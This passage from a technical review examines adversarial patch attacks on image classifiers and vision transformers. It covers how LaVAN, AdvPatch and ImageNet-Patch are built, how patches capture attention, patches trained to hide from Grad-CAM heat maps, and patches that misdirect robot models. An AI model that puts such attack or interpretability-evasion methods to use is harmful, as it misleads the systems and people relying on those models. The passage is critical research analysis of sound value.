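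Naseer and colleagues repeated the image-specific attack on a much larger scale, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They placed 42 by 42 pixel patches at random along the borders and allowed up to 1,000 rounds for each photograph. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00%. Assuming the photographs it had already mislabelled stayed mislabelled, the patches made it mislabel about 85% of the rest. That is lower than the 98% in the original experiment, perhaps because each patch had a tenth as many rounds. They also found that moving a patch slightly made the attack fail.

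### One patch for many pictures

To make a universal patch, Karmon and colleagues repeatedly picked one of 100 training photographs at random, pasted the patch at a random position, and adjusted it one step towards the shared target class and away from that photograph's source class. AdvPatch's training loop is similar, but it also varies the patch's size and angle.

Training stopped once the target had reached at least 90% confidence in 30 consecutive rounds. This rule selects a patch that works often, but doesn't guarantee that it works nearly always, because a less reliable patch can pass by luck. If a patch reaches that confidence in 90% of random rounds, the chance that any particular 30 rounds all succeed is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. For a patch that succeeds in 80% of rounds, the chance is only about 0.1%, but at a steady 80%, such a run would still occur after roughly 4,000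 rounds of training on average.

The revised paper covers 14 target classes, with one patch per target in each domain. Karmon and colleagues put every patch in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs that they had not used in training, which gives 1,400 tests per domain. Network-domain patches made the target the top answer in 89% of cases, and image-domain patches did so in 74.1%. Restricting the patch to valid pixels thus lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points.

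The January version describes patches for 20 targets and doesn't separate the domains. It reports the same 89% success rate when the target only has to be the top answer, but only 43% when the classifier must give the target at least 90% confidence. The classifier never kept its original answer, so the untargeted success rate was 100%. A comparison with LaVAN could therefore use 43%, 74.1%, 89% or 100%, depending on the version, the domain and the definition of success.

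Karmon and colleagues also moved each patch across the whole picture, testing it at every second pixel. If they did this both across and down, each photograph had 129 × 129 = 16,641 placements. On average, the classifier gave the target class at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions and stopped predicting the source class at 97%. In the January version of the paper, these figures are 82% and 98%. Universal patches are therefore not as sensitive to a one-pixel shift as image-specific patches are.

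The patch reached the same level of confidence much less often in the bottom right corner, at 43% in the January version. One likely reason is that the sweep included positions on top of the main object, where the patch both adds evidence for the wrong answer and hides evidence for the correct one. The corner test, not the sweep, supports the claim that LaVAN works without covering the object.

The two versions also differ on what the patches look like. In January, Karmon and colleagues wrote that a person would see only static, with no meaningful resemblance to the target. In the revised version, they reported that patches in both domains resemble their targets, with recognisable fur, eyes, beaks and overall shapes. A patch can therefore resemble its target, as AdvPatch's toaster patch does, without being large or printable.

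### Some targets are much easier than others

Karmon and colleagues broke down the image-domain results by source class and target class. These are some of their values for an easy target, baseball, and a hard one, volcano:

| Source class | Baseball patch | Volcano patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| iPod | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Mailbag | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Minivan | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Rapeseed | 0.99 | 0.38 |
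| Wing | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The caption describes the values as average scores for the target class, but the text treats them as success rates. A score of 0.45 can be enough to make the target the top answer, so an average of 0.45 could go with a success rate anywhere from under half to 100%. Each value also depends on only a few photographs, because the 100 test photographs are spread over many source classes. Still, the gap between baseball and volcano is large in every row here, which is hard to attribute to chance.

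The original photograph also matters. Averaged over all 14 targets, the value is 0.82 for pictures of a wing and 0.33 for pictures of a mailbag. The volcano patch worked best on wings and rapeseed, which often appear in photographs with open sky or landscape. Those backgrounds may already contain some features the network uses to recognize volcanoes, though the experiment didn't test this.

Success also varies by target class with AdvPatch's method, so the effect isn't specific to LaVAN's loss. Among the 100 targets that Fendley and colleagues tried with that method, success averaged 94.8% for the 15 easiest, 84.2% for the middle 15, and 34.9% for the 15 hardest. Banjo reached 98.4%, but "alp", a mountain scene, only 6.3%. They suggested that the real object's size, uniformity or flexibility might explain the differences, but left the question open. Size could explain the results for both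 volcano and alp, since each normally fills much of a photograph and a patch can show only a miniature one.

The success of universal attacks that don't use patches also varies with the target class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a targeted success rate of 95.3% for "bicycle" but 14.6% for "road" against the same type of network. It attributes the low rates to the network recognising some classes by colours or other coarse features, which are hard for an attack to imitate.

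An average over 14 targets therefore depends heavily on which 14 are chosen. Replacing one target on which the attack always succeeds with one on which it never does would lower the average by 7 percentage points, about half the gap between LaVAN's two domains.

### The two designs side by side

The patch sizes often used to compare the two attacks, 2% of the image for LaVAN and 10% for AdvPatch, come from different tasks. LaVAN's 89% success rate comes from patches whose pixels could take values outside the range an image can contain.

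The Amsterdam tutorial's version of AdvPatch is a closer comparison, because its patches were also upright and had a fixed size. Patches covering 2% of the image averaged a 64% success rate over five targets, while LaVAN averaged 74.1% in the image domain. The networks, targets and positions differed, so these results can't show which loss is better. They suggest that LaVAN can be so small mainly because its task is easier, and less because of its loss.

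| | AdvPatch | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A printable sticker that works in any scene | A study of how a small region away from the object can mislead a network |
| Objective | Raise the average log probability of the target | Raise the target logit and lower the source logit |
| Changes during training | Photograph, position, size and rotation | Photograph and position for universal patches; none for image-specific ones |
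| Pixel values | Valid values only | Any value (network domain) or valid values only (image domain) |
| Models | Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19 | Inception v3 |
| Targets in the main results | Toaster | 14 classes |
| Patch area | About 10% for roughly 90% targeted success, as Karmon and colleagues read the curves | 1.97% |
| Digital test | 400 random images for each patch size, at random positions | 100 unseen images, in the bottom right corner and then across the picture |
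| Test on a model not used in training | Yes | No |
| Printed test | Yes | No |

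## Why can a small patch outweigh the rest of the image?

A LaVAN patch changes the classifier's answer while covering less than 2% of the picture. The rest of the photograph is unchanged, and the whole object is usually still visible. Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch is more "salient" to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested that idea and disagreed. Later research on how networks combine evidence from different parts of a picture explains more of the effect.

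### Hiding the object or overriding it

Covering part of an object could make a classifier misclassify it, but can't explain why the classifier picks the attacker's chosen class. A half-hidden banana looks no more like a toaster than like any other wrong class. Brown and colleagues used a photograph of a toaster as a control, and it did far worse than a patch of the same size, though it hid as much of each picture. They counted only "toaster" answers, so the control doesn't show how often the photograph caused some other wrong answer.

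Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, measured the two effects separately. They divided each image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In one test, they applied severe ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, to randomly chosen squares. In the other, they used a version of LaVAN to optimise the pixels of a few squares for each image separately. The table gives untargeted success rates on images that both networks had classified correctly. DeiT-small is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of squares.

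| What they changed | Share of picture | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted squares | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted squares | 49% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 optimised square | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 4 optimised squares | 2% | 87.2% | 100% |

One optimised square harmed classification more than corrupting half the picture with scattered squares. The scattered squares may have hidden less of the object than a single block of the same area would have, but lost information can't explain such a large difference. The optimised pixels must therefore add evidence for a wrong answer.

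### The salience explanation

Brown and colleagues traced the weakness to the way people train image classifiers. A photograph may show several things, but its ImageNet label names only one, so a network trained on such labels must learn to report the most prominent item and disregard the rest. An attacker can therefore fool the network with a patch that is more prominent than the real objects.

They predicted from this that an object detector, which labels each object in a scene separately, would label a toaster patch "toaster" and handle the other objects as before. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on this as a general rule in *Give Me Your Attention*. They attacked DETR, a detector built partly from a transformer, with a patch near the top left corner that covered less than 0.64% of the picture. On one version of DETR, the patch lowered the detection score from 54.4 to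 31.8, even though they excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch. They had optimised the patch to make the detector miss objects, so this isn't a direct test of a toaster patch. But a patch can evidently disrupt distant parts of a scene even when the model doesn't have to choose a single item.

"Salient" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the patch has a large effect on the classifier's output, but that restates the result it is supposed to explain. Researchers can test the explanation if "salient" means that some measurement of the network's internal workings should single out the patch.

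### Tracing the error with gradients

Karmon and colleagues ran such a test by repairing attacked pictures. They started with a picture that a patch had turned from "killer whale" into "baseball" and changed it by small gradient steps until the classifier returned to "killer whale". The steps could change any pixel, inside or outside the patch. They added up the sizes of the changes to map where the repair had taken place. They also made maps by moving away from "baseball" instead of towards "killer whale".

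The repair extended beyond the patch, although one might expect it to concentrate there if the patch dominated how the network processed the picture. In the whale picture, much of the repair fell on the patch, but much also fell on the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car that was classified as an iPod with 98% confidence, the repair barely changed the patch and strengthened the front of the car.

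They then repeated the procedure on all the pictures from the corner test of their universal patches. On each map, they found the most heavily changed 42 by 42 window, ranking windows first by the largest single change and then separately by the total change, and counted how often it overlapped the patch at all.

| Patch values | Direction of repair | Overlap, by largest single change | Overlap, by total change |
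|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | Towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Any value | Away from the target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixels only | Towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixels only | Away from the target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

These small percentages should be compared with chance, because a randomly placed window would rarely overlap the patch. A 42-pixel window has 258 possible positions along each side of a 299-pixel picture, and 42 of them overlap a patch flush in the corner. The chance of overlapping in both directions is (42/258)², or about 2.65%. The largest total change fell on patches made of valid pixels about twice as often as expected by chance, while the other six figures are below chance.

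Corner windows would probably rank first less often than chance even without a patch, because objects usually sit near the middle of a photograph and the repairs tended to strengthen the object. Running the same procedure on pictures with an ordinary piece of background in the corner would give a better comparison. The count also includes only first places, so a patch that came a close second on every map would score 0%.

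A more basic difficulty is that the easiest place to fix an error may not be where it came from. Suppose toaster's lead over banana is a weighted sum of pixel values. The patch has 100 values with a weight of 0.05 each, and the attacker has set them all to 1, so they add 5 to toaster's lead. The banana has 100 values with a weight of −0.1 each and an average value of 0.2, so they subtract 2. Toaster wins by 3, entirely because of the patch. But the gradient for each pixel is its weight, which would be the same if the patch were blank, and it is twice as large in magnitude on the banana as on the patch. Gradient steps to fix the error would therefore change the banana more than the patch.

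Real networks aren't linear, so their gradients do depend on the pixels. Even so, optimisation may make a patch look unimportant on this kind of map, because the gradient over the patch approaches zero near the best pattern. When a patch is limited to valid pixel values, some pixels can get stuck at 0 or 1 while the gradient still points beyond that limit. That might be why these patches stood out more by total change, although Karmon and colleagues didn't test this and stopped training once a patch worked reliably.

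The experiment rules out a simple version of the salience claim, in which the patch makes the classifier ignore everything else. The classifier's output still depended on the whale and the car, and strengthening them often restored the correct label.

### Heat maps, and patches that avoid them

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) used a different kind of map and got a very different result. Grad-CAM, a common tool for explaining a classifier's answer, starts from the grid of feature values that a late layer computes. It weights each feature by how strongly it raises the logit of a chosen class on average, adds up the weighted features at each position, and discards negative totals. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a heat map of evidence for that class. Because Grad-CAM multiplies features by their weights, it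 comes closer to measuring what each region contributes. In the banana example, this would correctly credit the patch with 5.

One study placed targeted patches covering 8.2% of the picture in a corner. With ordinary patches, between 62% and 76% of the heat in the target class's heatmap fell on the patch, so by this measure the patches were highly salient.

They then trained patches to avoid the heat map, by adding a penalty for heat at the patch's position to the usual loss:

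| Network | Ordinary patch: targeted success | Ordinary patch: share of heat | Hiding patch: targeted success | Hiding patch: share of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The heatmaps showed no more heat on the hiding patches than their area would suggest, yet the patches still worked on most images. Subramanya and colleagues argued that the patch must cause the wrong answer, because the attacker changed nothing else, so a map that shows little heat there is wrong. The same reasoning applies to LaVAN's gradient maps. But a patch can depend on its surroundings. LaVAN's image-specific patches, for example, stopped working when shifted by one pixel. In such cases the patch still causes the wrong answer, but the evidence for the wrong class may come from the patch and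 its surroundings together.

Patches trained to evade Grad-CAM were less well hidden from a second tool, which slides a small black square over the picture and records how far the target's score falls at each position. This is closer to a direct test of cause. On a network trained to give more accurate heat maps, the second tool put 80.4% of the heat on ordinary patches and 31.6% on the evasive ones, which is still well above the patch's share of the area.

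A Grad-CAM heat map can miss a universal patch that controls the classifier's answer, even if the patch wasn't trained to evade it. Among 20 patches that Subramanya and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss, the patch's share of the heat ranged from 98.2% for a television patch to 0.0% for a bus patch. The bus patch still succeeded on 92.6% of images.

Dutta and Zhang's 2025 attack, IAP, computes a nearly invisible patch for each image. The hottest point on the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in about 70% of cases, ranging from 53.7% on ResNet-50 to 81.3% on the larger of two Swin Transformers. They took this as evidence that their patches don't draw the network's attention.

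But each patch covered only 14% of the picture, and the hottest point fell on it in about 30% of cases, roughly twice as often as chance. IAP also favours positions where Grad-CAM already finds evidence for the correct class, so some of those hits might have occurred without any patch. The figures show that the hottest point is an unreliable way to find an IAP patch. They are weak evidence of how much the patch contributes to the answer, and no evidence about AdvPatch or LaVAN, whose patches aren't designed to blend in.

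### Large receptive fields and simple averages

None of these maps shows how a small region can contribute so much. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) looks for an explanation in the last steps of a convolutional network, the type of network that AdvPatch and LaVAN originally attacked.

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer produces a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector called a local feature. The network averages the 49 local features and converts the average into logits. That conversion is linear, so converting each local feature into its own logits and then averaging gives the same result. These local logits show how much each cell contributes to each class's score.

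A cell's receptive field is the region of the picture that can influence it. This region grows from layer to layer. If each value depends on three adjacent values in the layer below, it depends on five values two layers down and seven values three layers down. In ResNet-50 the receptive field reaches 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the picture, so a patch anywhere in the picture can influence all 49 cells.

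An input within reach of an output doesn't necessarily influence it much. In the two-layer example, the five inputs feed into the output by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With three layers, the seven inputs have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. The centre's advantage over the edges grows as layers are added, so a patch mostly affects the cells nearest to it.

BagNet-17, a similar network with deliberately small receptive fields of 17 by 17 pixels, limits a patch's influence much more strictly. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 6 cells in each direction, or 36 of about 676 cells for a 224-pixel picture.

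One study examined ResNet-50's local logits, the class scores for each of the 49 cells in its feature map, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On clean photographs, 59.9% of the cells already supported a wrong class. The network still usually classifies such photographs correctly, presumably because the wrong cells disagree with one another or support their classes only weakly. Patches covering 3% of the picture raised the share of wrong cells to 84.4%, or about 12 more cells per photograph, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs.

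The patches also produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class. A simple average has no protection against such values. Suppose 41 of the 49 cells give the true class a logit of 10 and the target 0, while the other 8 cells give the target 60 and the true class 0:

```
true class:  41 × 10 / 49 = 8.4
target:       8 × 60 / 49 = 9.8
```

The target wins even though 41 cells support the true class and only 8 support the target. The true class would win if the network counted one vote per cell or capped each local logit at 15. Capping the logits would lower the target's average to 2.4.

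A patch that affects more cells needs less extreme values. With 12 affected cells, each would need to give the target class a value of just under 31 for that class to win, compared with just over 51 for 8 cells and 480 for one. Large receptive fields and averaging therefore reinforce each other. A network with small receptive fields limits the number of affected cells, but a few enormous values could still dominate the average, so Xiang and colleagues' defence also masks suspicious cells.

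The same example suggests why LaVAN's repairs could work without changing the patch. Small changes spread over the object can together outweigh the patch, even when it supplied all the evidence for the wrong answer. The target leads by a total of 70 before dividing by 49. Raising the true class's score by 2 in each of the 41 unaffected cells adds 82, which is enough to restore the correct label.

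This account keeps part of the salience idea, since the patch outweighs the real object by producing stronger evidence. But any network that averages scores with no upper limit is vulnerable, whether or not training on single labels makes it favor one prominent item.

The evidence comes from untargeted patches that Xiang and colleagues computed separately for each image, keeping the best result from five positions. Very large target logits should be even more useful for a universal patch, which has to work on backgrounds it wasn't optimized for, but they didn't measure whether universal patches produce such logits.

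### How a patch can capture attention in a transformer

Vision transformers instead combine evidence through attention. A typical one cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 squares and turns each into a vector called a token. An additional class token collects the evidence for the final answer. In every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It takes the dot product of each token's query with every token's key, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average the values. These attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the others.

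Because the weights depend on the picture, a patch can increase its own share of the average. If a query matches all 196 keys equally, each square gets a weight of about 0.5%. If the patch raises its key's dot product with that query to 8 while the others stay at 0, its weight becomes e⁸ / (e⁸ + 195), or 94%. Almost everything the query's token receives in this step then comes from the patch.

Lovisotto and colleagues explained how one key can match nearly all the queries. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. An attacker who moves the patch's key towards the cluster of queries makes it the best match for most of them. Large network weights make this easier by magnifying small changes in the patch. In the first layer of one transformer, ViT-B, a measure of that magnification rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

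They added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards high dot products between the patch's key and the queries. The patches were untargeted, image-specific, and one square in size. This is the accuracy that remained on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the version of the term aimed at the class token:

| Network | No patch | Ordinary loss | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | Does not apply |
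| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% |

Capturing attention made the attack much stronger on ViT-B but barely changed the result on DeiT-B. On one version of DETR, a patch optimized only to capture attention in the first transformer layer, with no loss term for the detector's answers, cut the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1. This is good evidence that capturing attention can cause a failure by itself, at least in that detector.

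In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently trained patches to draw attention, using the attention weights after softmax instead of the dot products before it. Under their attack on a single square, DeiT-S was 16.3 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50, although it had been 18.7 points more accurate under a faint attack on the whole image. Lovisotto and colleagues tested the *Patch-Fool* loss under their own conditions and found that it did worse than their own loss. They attributed this to softmax being nearly flat near 0 and 1, the same problem that LaVAN avoids by using logits.

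Researchers have since used the technique against robots controlled by models that take in camera pictures and written instructions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trains a universal patch to draw attention wherever it appears in the picture. *DRIFT* (2026) measured how a patch changed attention from the word "bowl" in a robot's instructions. The region where the patch was placed received 1.7% of that attention in the clean picture and 28% to 33% with the patch in place, compared with 3.5% for an average region of its size. The measurement covers the first three steps of one failed attempt to pick up the bowl, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

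How much attention a patch captures also depends on the network's design. Some detectors use deformable attention, in which each token draws on only a few selected locations, so a patch elsewhere receives no attention from that token. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that overcomes this limit with two patches, one of which shifts the selected locations towards the other.

It is less clear whether AdvPatch and LaVAN capture attention without a special loss. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) say that such patches "hijack" it. Their evidence is that tokens overlapping a patch have unusually high entropy, meaning their values are spread more evenly. High entropy helps locate a patch but doesn't measure attention. Lovisotto and colleagues give a reason to expect a smaller effect. With the ordinary loss, the part of the gradient that would change the attention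 weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that changes the values. The optimisation therefore mainly changes what the patch contributes when other tokens attend to it, and has much less effect on how strongly they attend.

Gu and colleagues nevertheless found signs of attention capture with their version of LaVAN, which had no attention term. They repeated LaVAN's gradient measurements using patches that covered 2% of the image. The patch accounted for 1.4% to 2.1% of the total gradient on ResNet-50, about what its area would suggest, but 5.3% to 6.3% on DeiT-small. DeiT's attention maps also shifted towards the patch. Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 optimisation steps, compared with 250 for Lovisotto and colleagues, which may have given a weak gradient time to build up a large change.

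High attention doesn't prove influence either. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how vision transformers can attend heavily to plain background even without an attack. A stronger test is to change the attention and see how that affects the attack. When Gu and colleagues evened out DeiT's attention weights so that no single square could dominate, the network became harder to fool with adversarial patches.

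## How do size, position and the model under attack change the result?

In most experiments so far, the researchers attacked the same network they had used to make the patch. An attacker often doesn't know which network is running, how large the patch will look to the camera, or where it will appear in the picture. AdvPatch's black-box test offers limited help because the network it attacked was closely related to one used to make the patch. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test in *ImageNet-Patch*, with ten patches and 127 networks.

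### Ten patches on 127 networks

Each ImageNet-Patch patch is 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, or 4.98% of the area, and has its own target class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues made the patches with AdvPatch's ensemble method on three fairly old networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They minimised a loss summed over all three:

`minimise over d:  E[ sum over networks m and photographs j of L(x_j with A*d pasted in, target, m) ]`

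Here d is the patch, A is a random rotation and shift, and L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of the target. This is AdvPatch's objective with the networks written out. Rotation is limited to 22.5 degrees, as in AdvPatch, but the patch size is fixed. Each patch was trained for 5,000 rounds on only 20 photographs.

They then pasted every patch into 5,000 other photographs, with new random rotations and shifts. These are averages over the ten patches for some of the networks:

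| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
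| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Salman) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Engstrom) | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Wong) | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

Targeted success fell from 26–61% on the three source networks to 2–11% on three ordinary networks not used to train the patches. GoogLeNet, one of those three, still lost about a third of its correct answers, but it gave the attacker's chosen label only 9% of the time. Whether AdvPatch "transfers" therefore depends on whether success means reducing accuracy or producing the chosen label.

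Many of the failures were near misses. GoogLeNet ranked the target among its top five answers for 32.6% of the pictures and among its top ten for 48.2%, whereas chance would put a given class in the top ten about 1% of the time. The patches evidently raised the target's score on a network they weren't made for, but often not enough to make it the top answer. MobileNet ranked the target in its top ten for only 14.1% of the pictures.

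Even the source networks resisted the patches better than earlier results would suggest. In the Amsterdam tutorial, patches of roughly this size reached targeted success rates of 86% to 94% on ResNet-34. But those patches were trained against only one network, were always upright, and used 4,500 training photographs instead of the 20 used for ImageNet-Patch. ImageNet-Patch is best treated as a test of ten particular patches, made with little computation so that other researchers can reuse them. Pintor and colleagues describe its results as approximate and recommend attacking a network directly for an accurate measurement.

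### Steering the answer and spoiling it

The bottom three networks in the table had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. Those alterations were spread over the picture, not confined to a patch. The patches almost never made these networks choose the target class, but still lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, not much less than MobileNet's 20.

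Part of any such loss comes from covering up the picture, and a patch of random pixels covers just as much. Pintor and colleagues tested random patches on all 127 networks as a control, and each network's accuracy could be predicted almost directly from its accuracy on clean pictures. With the optimised patches the relationship was looser, and the adversarially trained networks did better than their clean accuracy predicted. They published the comparison only as plots, which show that the optimised patterns matter but not how much of the 13 to 16 points came from covering alone.

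Training on far more pictures than standard ImageNet contains didn't reliably protect networks. One network's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.4%, with a targeted success rate of 0.8%. Another's fell from 73.5% to 50.7%, with a targeted success rate of 10.4%, which is about as bad as Inception v3.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tried the same ten patches on some newer networks, and then added camera-like noise to the patched pictures:

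| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Targeted success | Targeted success with Gaussian noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same design as the adversarially trained ones, which makes it a useful comparison. Its 7.0% rate is low but at least 14 times theirs, so adversarial training does seem to make a network harder to steer.

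Noise made the patches about four times as effective on ResNet-50. It may have done so by weakening the evidence for the true class, which would fit the near misses on GoogLeNet, though Kumar and Agarwal didn't test this explanation. Suppose a patch raises the target's logit to 8 while the true class stays at 10. If noise lowers the true class's logit to 7, the target wins without its own logit rising further. Noise alone would hardly push pictures towards the attacker's chosen class, so the rise in targeted success must come from the combination of patch and noise. A transfer rate measured on clean, sharp photographs may therefore understate how often a patch works on pictures from a poor camera.

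### How size changes the result

Fendley and colleagues, who tested patches on ResNet-50, found that size mattered more than rotation or position. Success dropped sharply once the patch's side fell below about 30% of the picture's side. For a square, that is 9% of the area, close to the 10% that Karmon and colleagues read from the AdvPatch curves. An ImageNet-Patch patch is only 22% as wide as the picture. This small size, as well as the change of network, may help explain why it transfers poorly.

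*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) introduces the PatchMap benchmark and tests smaller sizes by shrinking the same ImageNet-Patch patches. When the patch that targets "plate" was pasted at random positions, its untargeted success on ResNet-50 fell from 39% at 50 by 50 pixels to 19% at 25 by 25, a quarter of the area. Success for the "electric guitar" patch fell from 32% to 19%. A patch optimised at 25 by 25 pixels would probably have done better, because shrinking a finished patch blurs its fine detail and ImageNet-Patch's training never varied the size.

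A larger patch can also change the kind of failure. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked robots whose controlling models write out or sketch a plan before the robots move. The attack aims to make the robot pick up a different object from the one the user asked for. With a patch size of around 1.9%, one of the robots mostly did what the user wanted. At 2.6% it stayed nearly still, and it moved towards the attacker's object only with larger patches. Disrupting the correct behaviour took a smaller patch than producing the attacker's chosen behaviour. The same gap appears in ImageNet-Patch between lost accuracy and targeted success.

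### Where the patch goes

Size and position are much easier to separate on a computer than in a photograph of a real scene. For PatchMap, Kimhi and colleagues pasted a patch into a photograph, recorded ResNet-50's prediction and confidence, moved the patch two pixels, and repeated this over a grid of 112 by 112 positions. They counted only photographs that the network had classified correctly without the patch, and they treated any wrong prediction as a success for the attack.

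A grid like that is too slow to use as an attack, so they also compared three quick ways of choosing a position. The first picks one at random, and the second uses the best of four fixed offsets from the picture's centre. The third uses a segmentation network, a program that labels each pixel as part of an object or the background, and puts the patch where it covers the most object pixels. This third method needs no access to the classifier under attack.

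These are the untargeted success rates for the "plate" patch at full size. The figures for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, come from the journal version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025).

| Network | Random position | Fixed offset | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
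| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| CLIP | 44% | 43% | 47% |

Aiming the patch at the object beat a random position every time, by 3 to 7 points. The abstract reports a gain of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed positions. The 13 matches the comparison with fixed offsets, but the 8 is larger than any gain over random placement in this table. The best of four fixed positions also did worse than a random one on every network, which is odd, and Kimhi and colleagues don't say which offsets they used.

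Since any wrong answer counts as a success, the gain could come from hiding the object, from adding evidence for a wrong answer, or from both. A plain grey square at the same positions would have separated the two effects, but PatchMap doesn't include one.

### Why the best position scores so much higher

PatchMap tested patches across a full grid of positions. For 84% of photographs with the "plate" patch and 94% with the "electric guitar" patch, at least one position made ResNet-50 give a wrong answer. Random placement succeeded only 39% of the time for "plate" and 32% for "electric guitar".

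The random-placement rate is the share of positions where the patch works, averaged over all photographs. The best-position rate is the share of photographs in which the patch works in at least one of the 12,544 positions. If the patch worked at only 1% of positions in every photograph, the random-placement rate would be 1% and the best-position rate would be 100%.

The "plate" patch can fool 84% of photographs at some position, and random placement succeeds 39% of the time overall. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that, roughly, the patch works at about 46% of positions in an average vulnerable photograph. For the "electric guitar" patch, the same calculation gives 34%. The guitar patch can therefore fool more photographs, but on average it works at a smaller share of positions in each. This fits Kimhi and colleagues' curves, in which the guitar patch did better than the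 "plate" patch over the best 40% or so of positions and worse over the rest.

Taking the best of thousands of tries also picks up luck. If a patch had only a 1% chance of working at each of 100 unrelated positions, it would still work at one or more of them 63% of the time. Neighbouring positions on the grid aren't unrelated, so the real effect is smaller than 12,544 tries would suggest, but it goes in the same direction. This is probably why the best-position rate hardly falls as the patch shrinks:

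| Patch size | Share of picture | "Plate", best position | "Electric guitar", best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 4.98% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 | 1.25% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

A pattern optimised at 50 by 50 pixels loses most of its detail when shrunk to 10 by 10. Some of these photographs may have been so close to being misclassified that almost any small blot in the right place would have changed the result. Here too, a test with a plain square of the same size would have shown whether the pattern mattered.

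An attacker who wanted to use the best position would have to search for it on the picture she wants misclassified, with up to 12,544 queries to the network. Someone who leaves a sticker in a room can't do that. The 84% and 94% are upper limits on what these patches can do on this grid, and the figures for random positions are a better guide to what a universal patch would do in an unknown scene.

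The way the patches were chosen is another reason to read these rates as high. According to the journal version, Kimhi and colleagues picked these two because they had the highest best-position rates of ten patches in a trial on 50 photographs. The average for all ten was 81%. The two patches scored 84% and 94% in the trial, exactly the figures given for the full benchmark. That may be a coincidence. If the trial's numbers ended up in the main table by mistake, the headline figures come from only 50 photographs, and chance could shift them by 7 to 10 points either way.

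PatchMap has some plainer slips. Both versions describe a 10 by 10 patch as covering barely 2% of the picture. On a 224 by 224 picture it covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. The number of times they ran the network also varies, from over 100 million to 110 million to 150 million. The preprint describes a sweep over all 50,000 validation photographs and all ten patches, which would take nearly 19 billion runs. The journal version gives a breakdown that adds up:

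`2,000 photographs × 2 patches × 3 sizes × 12,544 positions = 150,528,000`

Excluding positions where the patch would extend past the frame reduces this to about 118 million, which may explain the lower figures. Both versions also credit ImageNet-Patch to the wrong researchers. None of this invalidates the comparison between random and object-guided placement, but the benchmark has 2,000 photographs and two patches, which differs from the preprint's description.

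### The 2020 study that found position hardly mattered

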